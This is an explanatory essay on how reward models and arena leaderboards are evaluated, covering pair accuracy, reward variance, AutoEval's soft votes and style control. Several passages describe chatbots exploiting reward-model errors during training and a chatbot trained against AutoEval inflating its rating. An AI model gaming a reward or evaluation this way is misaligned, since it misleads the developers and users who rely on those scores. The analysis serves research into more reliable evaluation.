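The term a is the part of the reward model's score that is the same for every answer by a given chatbot, and b is the part specific to one answer. A comparison between two chatbots depends on both terms, but when both answers come from the same chatbot, a cancels and only b matters. A reward model with an accurate a and a useless b therefore ranks chatbots very well but is worthless for training. If b is accurate and a is useless, the model ranks chatbots wrongly but can still identify the better of two answers by the same chatbot.

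This suggests that some model preference bias does no harm in training. If Skywork-RM added four points to everything Gemma-SimPO wrote, the extra points would cancel when a developer used Skywork-RM to train Gemma-SimPO. But a reward model can only add points based on features of the text, and these vary from answer to answer. Llama's answers that resemble Gemma-SimPO's would then score higher than its other answers, and training would push Llama toward that style.

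Pair accuracy also has this problem, because every battle in PPE is between two different chatbots. The reward model that only recognizes authors would agree with voters in 64% of battles between A and B, 64% between B and C and 76% between A and C. Its average of 68% would be higher than that of any of the nine real reward models. Pair accuracy is a better guide than a system ranking only to the extent that the chatbots in the test are close in strength, because knowing the author then helps less in guessing the winner.

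The correctness half of PPE avoids this, since all 32 answers to a prompt come from one chatbot. It still predicted the votes slightly worse than pair accuracy on battles did, although this advantage should have made it predict them especially well. Accuracy averaged over the five subjects has a correlation of about 0.6 with the final ratings. Frick and colleagues note that correctness and human preference don't always align. People also ask chatbots for help with tasks that no program can check, such as planning a vacation or drafting an apology. The ideal test would have people vote between two answers by the same chatbot, but PPE does not include one.

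Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) give partly similar advice in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*. They found that existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of chatbots after optimization. For a more reliable benchmark, they recommend that the better and worse answers differ as little as possible apart from correctness, that each prompt come with many comparisons, and that the answers come from a variety of models. The last recommendation fits the argument about authorship as long as both answers in each comparison come from the same model, as in the correctness half of PPE, which uses four chatbots but never compares one with another.

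### How much rests on nine reward models

With only nine reward models, the correlation of 0.77 for pair accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 0.95, so pair accuracy could be an excellent predictor or a poor one. The correlation of −0.05 for Spearman's ρ is also uncertain, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 0.6, so the experiment doesn't rule out that system rankings have some value.

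The result depends heavily on two reward models, Athene-RM-70B and Athene-RM-8B, which had the highest pair accuracies and produced the two best chatbots. Without them, the correlation between pair accuracy and the final ratings drops from 0.71 to 0.28. Four of the nine people who wrote the PPE paper also helped create Athene-70B, the chatbot that most of *JuStRank*'s judges overrated, and several of them run the arena. Voters saw no names, so they could not have favored the Athene reward models on purpose. But the pattern may show that one team was good at modeling arena voters, not that pair accuracy predicts success in general.

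Frick and colleagues also tried many measurements, and their main charts show more than 70 correlations for different combinations of measure and subject. With nine reward models, a measure unrelated to the outcome would still produce a correlation above 0.67 or below −0.67 about one time in twenty, so a few correlations that strong should appear by luck. Many of the measures overlap, and pair accuracy did well across subjects, so luck alone is less likely to explain the main finding than to explain any single number, such as the 0.80.

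The choice of prompts and judges also helped the benchmark predict the results. Most of the training prompts came from the same pool of 50,000 battles as the benchmark, and the final judges were visitors to the same site. A company that trains a chatbot for lawyers should not expect agreement with arena voters to predict its results as accurately.

All nine runs trained the same starting chatbot with DPO, and the researchers warn that other chatbots and methods may behave differently. DPO was *off-policy* here, meaning the chatbot wrote all its answers before training began. In *online* reinforcement learning, which is *on-policy*, the chatbot keeps writing new answers as it changes, and the reward model scores each batch. This gives the chatbot many more chances to find answers that the reward model overrates. The size of the scores also matters in online training, whereas DPO ignores it.

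### Accurate scores can still train slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward model can order every pair of answers correctly and still be nearly useless for online training. The paper studies policy gradient methods, the usual kind of online reinforcement learning for chatbots. These methods sample several answers to a prompt, score them, and make those with above-average scores more likely. If all the scores are close to the average, the chatbot barely changes.

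Razin and colleagues measure this with *reward variance*, the average squared distance between the scores of the chatbot's own answers and their mean:

Var(r) = E[ (r(x, y) − mean score)² ]

Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give a bad, a fair or a good answer. One reward model scores these answers 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Both have a pair accuracy of 100%, but the first model's scores have 1,600 times the variance of the second's. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to Var(r)^(−1/3), other things being equal. The minimum time is therefore almost 12 times as long with the second reward model.

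Multiplying the second reward model's scores by 40 would solve the problem in this example. But researchers usually put reward models on a common scale before training. Reward variance then shows how widely a reward model's scores for one chatbot's answers are spread on that scale. A reward model may give very different scores to a weak chatbot's answers and a strong one's, but almost the same score to two answers by the strong one. The best reward model can therefore differ from one chatbot to the next.

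Conversely, a reward model that gives one excellent answer a very high score but ranks all the others backwards has a pair accuracy close to zero, yet it can quickly train a chatbot to give the excellent answer. Razin and colleagues do not dismiss accuracy. A more accurate reward model is usually harder to exploit, which can matter more than speed in a long training run.

For their main experiment, the researchers used ArmoRM, one of the nine reward models in PPE, as a stand-in for human judgment. They trained five reward models on its preferences, varying the share of training pairs generated by Pythia-2.8B, the chatbot they were about to train. The rest of the pairs came from a public data set of other models' answers. They made a sixth reward model by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order.

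| Share of training pairs written by the chatbot | Reward variance | Accuracy on the chatbot's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| *Squeezed ArmoRM* | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass through the training prompts, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the improvement in ArmoRM's score. For accuracy on the chatbot's own answers the correlation was −0.28, and for accuracy on other models' answers it was −0.51. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The squeezed ArmoRM improved the chatbot much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. In the first few passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score faster than training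 on ArmoRM itself.

The negative figure for accuracy on the chatbot's own answers depends heavily on the squeezed reward model, which the researchers built to be accurate but ineffective. The other five reward models rank in the same order by accuracy on the chatbot's answers as by reward variance, so the experiment does not show which of the two helped. With six reward models, the interval for the correlation of 0.83 runs from about 0.1 to 0.98.

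The last two columns of the table support the argument about authorship. The reward model that never saw the chatbot's answers in training was the least accurate of the five on those answers. It was the most accurate on other models' answers, so a benchmark made of them would have ranked it first. Razin and colleagues found that reward models like this one trained the chatbot poorly and tended to cause over-optimization.

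These results don't contradict PPE. In the PPE experiment, DPO used only the order of the answers, not their scores, so compressing a reward model's scores without changing their order would have produced the same chatbot. But no people voted in the reward variance experiments, and ArmoRM is a weak substitute for human voters. In PPE it agreed with arena voters in 60.6% of battles, barely more than the formula that favors length.

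### Picking the best draft and training on the scores

*RewardBench 2* directly compared the two main uses of a reward model. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores about 25%. To test whether the benchmark's scores predict anything useful, the researchers first had 113 reward models pick the best of 16 drafts by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open chatbot that had not yet gone through preference training, on seven sets of tasks, including math, code and factual questions. The benchmark's scores correlated at 0.87 with the quality of the chosen drafts.

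They then used 17 reward models to train the same chatbot with PPO, a common policy gradient method. Reward models with very low scores gave poor results, but the benefit of a better score soon leveled off. Reward models built from the right starting model, with scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all brought the chatbot to about the same level, close to the 60.3 points that DPO reached with the same preference data. The chatbot had scored 54.1 before training.

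Razin and colleagues' theory helps explain the difference. A reward model used to pick the best draft only needs to put the right answer first, and if it orders all the drafts correctly, no other reward model can do better. The size and spacing of its scores don't matter for this, though they affect every step of PPO. PPE's version of DPO is closer to picking drafts, because the model learns to imitate whichever of 16 answers the reward model scores highest. This may partly explain why pair accuracy did well there.

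Some of the highest-scoring reward models on *RewardBench 2* gave disappointing results in PPO because they came from a different line of models than the chatbot. Reward models built on Llama 3.1 Instruct often failed to improve Tulu 3, even though Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same base model. Reward models also did worse if their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. *RewardBench 2* reports the same pattern with other benchmarks and advises developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own chatbot instead of downloading the finished reward model.

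Building the reward model and the chatbot from the same model family did not help in the PPE experiment. Skywork's reward model built on Llama 3.1 failed to improve Llama 3.1, while InternLM2-7B-Reward, from an unrelated family, produced the third-best chatbot. The PPE and *RewardBench 2* experiments differ in training method and in the measure of success. *RewardBench 2* scored its PPO runs by their average on nine benchmark tasks, without human votes, so a reward model could have made the chatbot more pleasant to talk to without raising its score.

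### Tests with online training in 2026

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, asked which of a reward model's mistakes matter in online training. In the simplest version of their model, each answer has an adjustable number, its logit, that determines how likely the chatbot is to give it. During training the logit changes at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V)

where π(y) is the current probability of the answer and V is the chatbot's average score. An answer with a low probability changes slowly even if its score is excellent.

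Suppose a chatbot gives a bad answer 49% of the time, a mediocre one 50% and an excellent one 1%, and the true rewards are 0, 0.5 and 1. The average reward is 0.26. The mediocre answer's logit grows at 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.12, and the excellent answer's at 0.01 × 0.74 = 0.0074. The chatbot therefore moves toward giving the mediocre answer and can keep giving it for a long time. If a reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer a 0, the average would drop to 0.01, the mediocre answer's logit would shrink and the excellent answer's would grow. The mistake helps here, even though scoring the bad and mediocre answers the same lowers the reward model's pair accuracy.

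Other mistakes make no difference, such as a wrong score for an answer that the chatbot almost never gives. This has been proven only for a limited training time. The longer training runs, the rarer the answer must be for its score not to matter, and this threshold shrinks exponentially, so a chatbot trained for a long time can still learn to exploit a rare mistake.

Shang and colleagues used these results to design versions of pair accuracy that give more weight to harmful mistakes. In experiments with chatbots from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, the new measures usually predicted performance after RLHF better than ordinary accuracy did. The correlations were still sometimes weak, so even a measure designed around the chatbot and the training method can't replace testing the reward model in training.

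*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) includes a test set built from Chatbot Arena data, but the paper aims to measure how well reward models adapt to individual users. The ranking of reward models on that set had a Spearman correlation of only 0.03 with their ranking after PPO training, compared with 0.37 for the paper's own benchmark. These values are consistent with rankings of about six reward models, and with so few, even a correlation of 0.37 could easily arise by chance.

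*R-Align* (2026) challenges PPE more directly. It trained the chatbot Qwen3-8B online with two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which write out their verdicts. The two had similar pairwise accuracy on three benchmarks, including PPE's set of arena votes. The chatbot kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but with RRM-32B its average score on general questions, science, code and following instructions collapsed. This is only one pair of reward models, but it shows that models with similar accuracy on arena votes can produce opposite results in training. The reward rose steadily in both runs, so only separate tests of the chatbot revealed the collapse.

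## AutoEval: Arena's own reward model in place of voters

In all of these experiments, researchers used human votes or other checks to judge reward models. Arena has since begun using a reward model in place of some human votes. *Introducing AutoEval to the Arena leaderboards* and Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) both date the launch to 30 July 2026. Arena says the system can rate a new chatbot in under an hour, while collecting enough human votes takes days. The leaderboard labels these early scores "AutoEval", and Arena updates them once enough people have voted, so an error on the public leaderboard should be temporary.

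### From score differences to a rating

Arena trained AutoEval's reward model on millions of its own votes. AutoEval turns the model's scores into a rating in four steps:

1. It samples real prompts from live battles, along with the answers that other chatbots gave.
2. The new chatbot answers the same prompts, and its answer replaces one of the two originals.
3. The reward model scores both answers, and a softmax function turns the difference into a "soft" vote, a probability between 0 and 1.
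4. Arena combines the soft votes with people's votes on other chatbots and fits the ratings with its usual method.

With two answers, the softmax is the same as the sigmoid, so the soft vote for the new chatbot is v = σ(r_new − r_old). Suppose the new chatbot answers four prompts against an opponent rated 1450, with margins of +1.2, +0.3, −0.4 and −0.9. The soft votes are 77%, 57%, 40% and 29%, which average 50.8%. This puts the new chatbot about 6 points ahead, at 1456. Counting wins would give 50% and a rating of 1450.

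In practice there are many opponents. If human votes hold their ratings R_i steady, and one leaves out corrections such as style control, the new chatbot's rating R is the number that solves

(1/N) · Σ v_i = (1/N) · Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((R_i − R)/400))

The left side is the average soft vote, and the right side is the expected win rate of a chatbot rated R against the same opponents. CHARM used a similar equation, but it took the rating as known and adjusted the scores until they matched it.

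Taking prompts from live battles avoids a problem in *CHARM* and *JuStRank*, where the reward models and the voters judged answers to different prompts. Soft votes also allow for disagreement among people, and a soft vote of 50% affects the ratings the same way a tie does. But soft votes require a calibrated reward model.

### How often the reward model matches a voter

Arena reports that its text reward model predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 do as judges. It is unclear whether the 8–10% figure means percentage points. The reward model had the advantage of training on arena votes, and the three judges were no longer the newest available. GPT-5.5, for example, had joined the text leaderboard in April.

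*DualEval* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) gives absolute figures for a proprietary reward model that Arena developed internally. Four of the paper's nine authors list Arena as an affiliation. The model has 32 billion parameters, and Arena trained it on more than five million human preferences. AutoEval may use a different version, but both are Arena reward models that were trained on large numbers of human comparisons and score one answer at a time.

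The paper, published a month before AutoEval's launch, combines preferences with results on tests that have correct answers. To check the preference side, Li and colleagues compared Arena's reward model and a public one from Skywork with human votes, leaving out ties:

| Type of prompt | Votes | Arena's reward model | Skywork's public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
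| Math | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 votes, Arena's model matched the voter about 75% of the time and Skywork's about 62%. The samples are small, so the 95% interval for Arena's math figure is wide, from about 80% to 92%. The Skywork model has only 8 billion parameters, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Arena's votes from the effect of a larger model.

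### Random errors shrink, but biases don't

A judge that disagrees with a quarter of voters may still be reliable enough to replace them, because some of the disagreement is among the voters and the reward model's real mistakes can cancel out over many battles. For N independent votes between evenly matched chatbots, the random error in the win rate has a standard deviation of 0.5/√N, which is 5 percentage points for 100 votes and 1.1 points for 2,000. Soft votes usually vary less than whole votes, so their random error is smaller.

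One person can cast several arena votes, so the votes aren't fully independent. The vote data in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) doesn't identify the voters, so this is hard to correct for. If 200 people cast ten votes each, with a correlation of 0.05 between votes by the same person, the 2,000 votes would carry about as much information as 1,400 independent ones. The random error would rise from 1.1 to about 1.3 percentage points.

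A bias toward one chatbot's style is more serious, because collecting more votes does nothing to reduce it. If the bias adds b to the chatbot's win rate, the typical total error is

√(b² + 0.25/N)

With a bias of 3 percentage points, this gives:

| Votes | Random error alone | Random error and bias together |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 5.8 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 3.2 points |
| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 3.0 points |
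| 1,000,000 | 0.05 points | 3.0 points |

A bias of 3 percentage points shifts a rating by about 21 points, which is most of the gap between first and tenth place in November 2026. A million soft votes would make the rating look extremely precise without removing that bias.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes systematic errors in language models used as judges, such as sensitivity to the prompt and to the order of the answers. Arena's reward model scores each answer separately, so the order can't affect its scores, but the model can still favor a style.

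### Drifting preferences, ties and long conversations

Arena lists several difficulties in training the reward model, some of which could cause systematic errors. One is that people's preferences change, so the model has to learn from old votes while adapting to recent ones. Chen and colleagues found that "both are bad" votes rose among returning voters as well as newcomers. But voters' choices between unchanged chatbots showed no trend in 2024, which suggests that a reward model a few months out of date can still rank chatbots well.

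Ties are also hard to learn from, because a tie may mean that both answers were good or both were bad. This matters little for a rating, but if a reward model is trained only to choose between answers, its scores have no natural zero and can't reliably separate the two cases. *DualEval* treats a pair as "both bad" if the better answer's score is in the lowest 15%. Since the scores can have a different offset for each prompt, this rule could mark good answers to some prompts as bad.

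In a conversation with several turns, the final vote may depend on something a chatbot wrote much earlier. When AutoEval replaces an answer, the user's later messages also still respond to the original chatbot, so the new one has to continue a conversation that it might have led elsewhere. Votes that depend on earlier context became more common when Arena began counting those from one-on-one chats converted into battles. These battles include earlier context and involve longer and harder prompts, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

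Coding is hard to judge because people consider how the program works and looks as well as how the code is written. As chatbots improve, obvious failures also become rarer, so the reward model has to judge smaller differences.

### A test on chatbots released later

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to rate the chatbots released afterwards. The chatbots' AutoEval scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with the ratings from human votes, and most fell well within the human ratings' confidence intervals. Arena also compared more than 40 chatbots in pairs. AutoEval picked the better chatbot over 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 rating points, and every time when it exceeded 15.

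The separation in time strengthens the test, because the reward model could not have memorized votes on chatbots that did not exist when its training data ended. It also had to score answers that may have differed in style from those it was trained on. Arena began counting votes from converted chats in May, after the training data ended, so the mix of votes behind the human ratings changed too.

The correlation of 0.98 is less informative than it looks, because a high correlation is easier to reach when the chatbots' ratings are widely spread. It would allow typical errors of about 12 points if the ratings had a standard deviation of 60 points, but only about 4 points if the standard deviation were 20.

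The test chatbots probably covered a wide range. The changelog records 16 additions to the text leaderboard between 1 May and 30 July, from the small granite-4.1-8b to Claude Fable 5, which led the leaderboard in early September. The other test chatbots must have come from elsewhere, such as unlisted variants or other leaderboards.

The pairwise results are stronger evidence, but they also depend on the range of ratings. If 41 chatbots were spread evenly over 200 rating points, they would form 820 pairs, with about 700 more than 15 points apart and only about 40 between 10 and 15. AutoEval could get all 40 wrong and still rank about 95% of the pairs more than 10 points apart correctly. The "over 90%" result is impressive only if it refers to pairs between 10 and 15 points apart.

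AutoEval's perfect record on pairs more than 15 points apart is stronger evidence of its accuracy. In the same example, nearly 40 pairs would be between 15 and 20 points apart. If AutoEval's ratings were typically off by 10 points, it should reverse about one in nine of them. Getting every pair right suggests typical errors of about 5 or 6 points, or less than one percentage point in win rate. If so, large biases toward particular chatbots must have been rare in this group.

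*DualEval* found much weaker agreement with the arena. Li and colleagues had 18 chatbots answer 200 to 300 arena prompts in each of three subjects, then ranked the chatbots by the scores Arena's reward model gave their answers. The rank correlations with the matching public leaderboards were 0.85 for coding, 0.86 for math and 0.87 for other expert knowledge, although the chatbots ranged from 3rd to 197th place overall. With Skywork's reward model, the correlations were 0.51, 0.54 and 0.25.

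This disagreement may come from the choice of prompts, which another language model had selected and which did not exactly match those on the leaderboards. AutoEval takes its prompts from live battles, which may account for much of its better result. The reward model's biases could also have contributed to the disagreement. Having too few prompts can't explain most of it, because when the researchers resampled the prompts, the 95% interval for a typical chatbot's rank was only one or two places wide.

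### The same voters on both sides

Arena trained AutoEval's reward model on data from its visitors and tested it against visitors' votes. Many visitors return. In the votes from 2023 and 2024, Chen and colleagues found 24,508 voter identifiers that appeared over a period of at least a month. Splitting the votes by date therefore keeps the chatbots in the training and test sets separate, but the same people may have voted in both.

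This is reasonable if the aim is to predict the arena's ratings, but it doesn't show that the reward model tracks the preferences of people in general. If arena visitors tend to reward confident mistakes, the reward model will learn to do the same, and its ratings will still agree with theirs.

A different group of voters would provide a better test. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown*, which also ranks chatbots by human votes, could serve as an outside reference. The closest Arena's announcement comes to an outside test is for images. Arena reports that its reward model for image generation was more than 9 points ahead of the next best model of its type on MMRB2, a benchmark from Meta. But this is weak evidence about AutoEval's text ratings, and Arena reported the result itself.

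The test also needs to compare AutoEval with a simple forecast that gives each new chatbot its predecessor's rating. Many new chatbots are updates of older ones, so this forecast might already produce a high rank correlation. AutoEval is valuable for how much it improves on this forecast, especially for chatbots that turn out much better or worse than expected.

No outside group appears to have published a check of AutoEval as of November 2026. *DualEval* isn't independent because its authors have ties to Arena, which also has a financial interest in the result because it sells evaluations. Outsiders could easily check AutoEval by recording its scores on the day they appear and comparing them with the later human ratings.

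### Using past errors to correct new ratings

Such a record could also make AutoEval's ratings more reliable. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (Tan and Zrnic, 2026) proposes correcting conclusions based on artificial data by using earlier cases where real data was also available. Applied to AutoEval, the method would subtract each past chatbot's AutoEval rating from its human rating, then add the average difference to a new chatbot's AutoEval rating.

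The past differences also give a confidence interval. With 40 past chatbots and a target of 90%, the interval is found by adding the second lowest and second highest differences to the new AutoEval rating. If these differences are −9 and +6, a rating of 1480 gets an interval from 1471 to 1486. Generating more soft votes would not shrink the interval to zero, because it includes the reward model's bias as well as random error.

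Tan and Zrnic tried their method on political surveys, using a language model to imitate the respondents. Ordinary confidence intervals were too narrow and missed the real survey averages, while the corrected intervals contained those averages at the intended rate of 85%.

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, meaning here that the new chatbot must be a typical member of the same group as the past ones. Tan and Zrnic show that the guarantee weakens as the new chatbot becomes less like the past ones. A chatbot trained to score well with the reward model would fit the assumption especially badly.

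### Chatbots trained against the reward model

Arena's results don't show whether AutoEval's ratings are accurate for chatbots trained against its reward model. Some of the test chatbots had probably learned from arena data in other ways. OpenAI, Google and xAI are among the companies that use LMArena's evaluations to improve their models (LMArena, 2026), and Arena shares conversation data with developers when it tests their unreleased models (Arena, 2026). AutoEval still predicted the votes well, which is mildly reassuring.

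A chatbot that learns what voters like should earn more of their votes, but training on the reward model's scores risks over-optimization.

Keeping the reward model private makes it harder for developers to train chatbots directly against it. A developer could still train a similar reward model on votes that Arena has released, then train a chatbot against that. If the two reward models shared some errors, the chatbot would get an inflated AutoEval rating even though its developer never had access to Arena's model.

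Selection can cause a milder version of the same problem. Arena suggests using AutoEval to shortlist models before a full human evaluation. If a developer submits 20 equally good variants, and AutoEval's ratings have random errors of 5 points, the highest-scoring variant will be overrated by about 9 points on average. Human votes would reveal the overrating of the variant that goes forward, but if the variants differ in quality, voters might never see a better one that AutoEval underrated.

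A direct test would resemble the PPE experiment. Arena could train copies of a chatbot against AutoEval's reward model for different lengths of time, then compare their AutoEval ratings with their ratings from human votes. If the AutoEval ratings kept rising after the human ratings leveled off, the difference would measure how much training can inflate AutoEval ratings.

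## Style control: how the ranking changes when length and formatting are adjusted for

Arena publishes two text rankings based on the same votes, one unadjusted and one with style control, which adjusts for answer length and formatting. Some models rank dozens of places apart on the two lists, so a reward model can agree with one ranking but not the other.

Style control dates from August 2024, when many people were puzzled that GPT-4o-mini ranked so high on Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed these rankings partly to long, heavily formatted responses.

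### Adding style to the Bradley-Terry fit

To the two models' strengths, β_A and β_B, style control adds terms for their answers in the battle:

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

The four z values measure how much A's answer exceeds B's in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold passages written in markdown, a simple formatting code. The fit estimates a separate strength β for each model together with the γ coefficients, which are the same for all models.

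If a and b are the two answers' lengths, or their counts of some feature, then

z = normalize( (a − b) / (a + b) )

Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative to the length of the answers. A gap of 20 tokens gives a value of 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead uses tanh((a − b)/s), where s is the standard deviation of the differences, so a gap of 20 tokens counts the same however long the answers are.

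Normalizing puts the features on a common scale so that their coefficients can be compared. LMSYS ran the fit with all four features, with markdown alone and with length alone:

| Features in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than markdown. If normalizing means dividing by the standard deviation, as it usually does, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal one gains 0.249 in log-odds, equivalent to 43 rating points or a 56% win rate. Being one standard deviation ahead in all three markdown features adds only 13 points.

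Suppose, as an invented example, that model A leads model B by 60 points in the raw ranking, which corresponds to a 59% win rate. A's answers are typically 600 tokens long and B's 400, with similar formatting, so the proportional difference in length is 200/1,000, or 0.2. If the standard deviation of this measure is 0.3, A is ahead by 0.67 standard deviations. Multiplying by the length coefficient, 0.249, gives 0.166 in log-odds, or 29 rating points. Subtracting this length effect leaves A with a lead of about 31 points, or a 54% win rate between answers of equal length. If A's raw lead had been only 20 points, the adjustment would have put B 9 points ahead.

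### Which models rose and fell

The adjustment changed several well-known models' places in the overall ranking of August 2024:

| Model | Raw rank | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
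| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Five of these models started in sixth place because models can share a rank. The changes on hard prompts were also large. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second place to a tie for first, and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also lists Llama-3.1-405B among the models that rose substantially, but it gained only one place on hard prompts and none overall.

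### Adjusting for tone

Newer chatbots also seemed more cheerful than older ones, so LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025) tested whether tone affects votes. The researchers used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the chatbot's side of each conversation with one of five tones, from very negative to very positive. They then added the tones and the number of emoji to the regression.

Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, but these win rates don't adjust for which models wrote the answers. The regression does, and it found modest effects of tone. The coefficient was 0.029 for a very positive tone, −0.026 for a neutral one and −0.043 for a negative one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emoji count hardly mattered once the regression included tone, with a coefficient of −0.004. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick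 dropped in the adjusted ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose.

Very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. Arena suggests this is because some users had asked to be insulted, with prompts such as "Roast me", and liked the chatbots that did so.

A dull or irritable tone may also be more common in bad answers. LMArena's example of a negative tone is a reply to a riddle about a girl who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The chatbot complains about the wording and concludes that the girl has seven sisters, when she has one. In its example of a neutral tone, a chatbot asked for a ten-word sentence writes nine words. Voters could have rejected either answer for being wrong, and the regression would have attributed some of the loss to its tone.

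### The two rankings in 2026

The text leaderboard now applies style control by default. This was probably already standard by August 2025, when Arena made an exception for its search leaderboard because style affected votes differently there. Arena publishes rankings with and without style control for text, vision, search and documents. LMArena had planned to extend sentiment control to every category, but the leaderboard changelog lists no such change between July 2025 and October 2026. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how Scale AI's rival leaderboard also adjusts for style.

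The two text rankings of 22 October 2026 still differ considerably. The table combines Arena's raw ratings with the style-controlled ones collected by LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks benchmark results:

| Model | Raw rating | Raw rank | Style-controlled rating | Style-controlled rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1526 | 1 | 1517 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Max) | 1508 | 4 | 1491 | 13 |
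| Muse Wonder (Max) | 1501 | 7 | 1509 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1491 | 12 | 1503 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (High) | 1461 | 40 | 1482 | 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (xHigh) | 1457 | 43 | 1485 | 21 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol (Max) | 1444 | 66 | 1480 | 27 |

Only the gaps between models can be compared across the raw and style-controlled rankings. Claude Opus 5 led GPT-6.1 Sol by 64 points in the raw ranking, equivalent to a 59% win rate. With style control, the lead was 11 points, or 52%. Style therefore accounted for most of the lead, presumably because GPT-6.1 Sol writes shorter or plainer answers. In 2024 the adjustment helped Claude models and hurt one of OpenAI's, so it doesn't consistently favor one company.

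Among 18 leading models rated both with and without style control, the adjustment reverses the order of 22 of the 153 pairs, which gives a Kendall's τ of 0.71 between the two rankings. Many of these models have similar ratings, so τ would be higher across the whole leaderboard. Both rankings use the same battles, so the reversals don't come from different voters, prompts or answers.

### Bias or preference?

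LMSYS motivates style control with two imaginary models, one that gives accurate but terse answers and another that is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery answers with attractive formatting. If voters choose the second model because it looks more thorough, the raw ranking misleads anyone who wants correct answers. On this view, length and formatting are confounders, meaning that they distort the comparison, and the ranking should remove their effects.

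*Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, gives some support to this view. Crowdworkers, experts and language models compared deliberately flawed answers, and they rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes. Arena visitors write their own questions, so they may care more about whether the reply is true, but many ask about subjects they don't know and can't check a fluent answer.

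The opposing view is that style is part of an answer's quality. Someone comparing four phone plans may get more from a table than from paragraphs with the same facts, and a beginner may need a fuller explanation that an expert would skip. If these readers vote for the answer that helped them more, adjusting for style removes part of their preference from the ranking.

The word "confounder" also fits style poorly. Strictly, a confounder is an outside factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, but a chatbot produces its own formatting, which is one of the ways it wins votes. Some arena voters also tend to favor the answer on the left. The site decides which model goes there, so removing that effect discards no real preference between the models. Removing the effect of style, however, changes the question from which model people prefer to which they would prefer if both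 wrote in the same style. LMSYS accepts that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

Whether the raw or the style-adjusted ranking is more useful depends on how someone plans to use the model. The raw ranking is more useful to a company that plans to offer a chatbot unchanged, since its customers will get the style along with the substance. The adjusted ranking is more useful to a developer who can change the style with an instruction such as "answer in two short paragraphs".

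### Why regression cannot settle it

Better answers are often longer, and the arena's data can't be used to tell whether voters reward the length or the quality. Suppose a chatbot wins 62% of the battles in which its answer is much longer and 50% of those in which the lengths are equal. Voters may be impressed by length, or the chatbot may write more when it works through a problem step by step, and voters reward the reasoning. The recorded votes and lengths would be the same in both cases, so the regression would produce the same coefficient for length. Subtracting the length effect would correct a bias in the first case but penalize good work in the second. LMSYS gives step-by-step explanations as an example of something that might raise both length and quality.

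When LMSYS left length out of the fit, the markdown coefficients became roughly two to four times as large. Longer answers tend to have more formatting, so the fit attributed some of the effect of length to markdown. Researchers could detect this error because they had measured length. They had no measure of quality to add to the fit, so the length coefficient could be inflated in the same way without anyone noticing.

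If stronger models write longer answers because they have more to say, an inflated length coefficient lowers their adjusted ratings the most. In an extreme case, two chatbots are compared only with each other, and A's answer is always 50% longer than B's. The length term then has the same value in every battle, so the votes fit equally well whether A's lead is attributed to its strength, to length or to any mixture of the two. The real arena has many models whose answer lengths vary from prompt to prompt, which makes it possible to estimate a coefficient, but the estimate doesn't explain why longer answers win.

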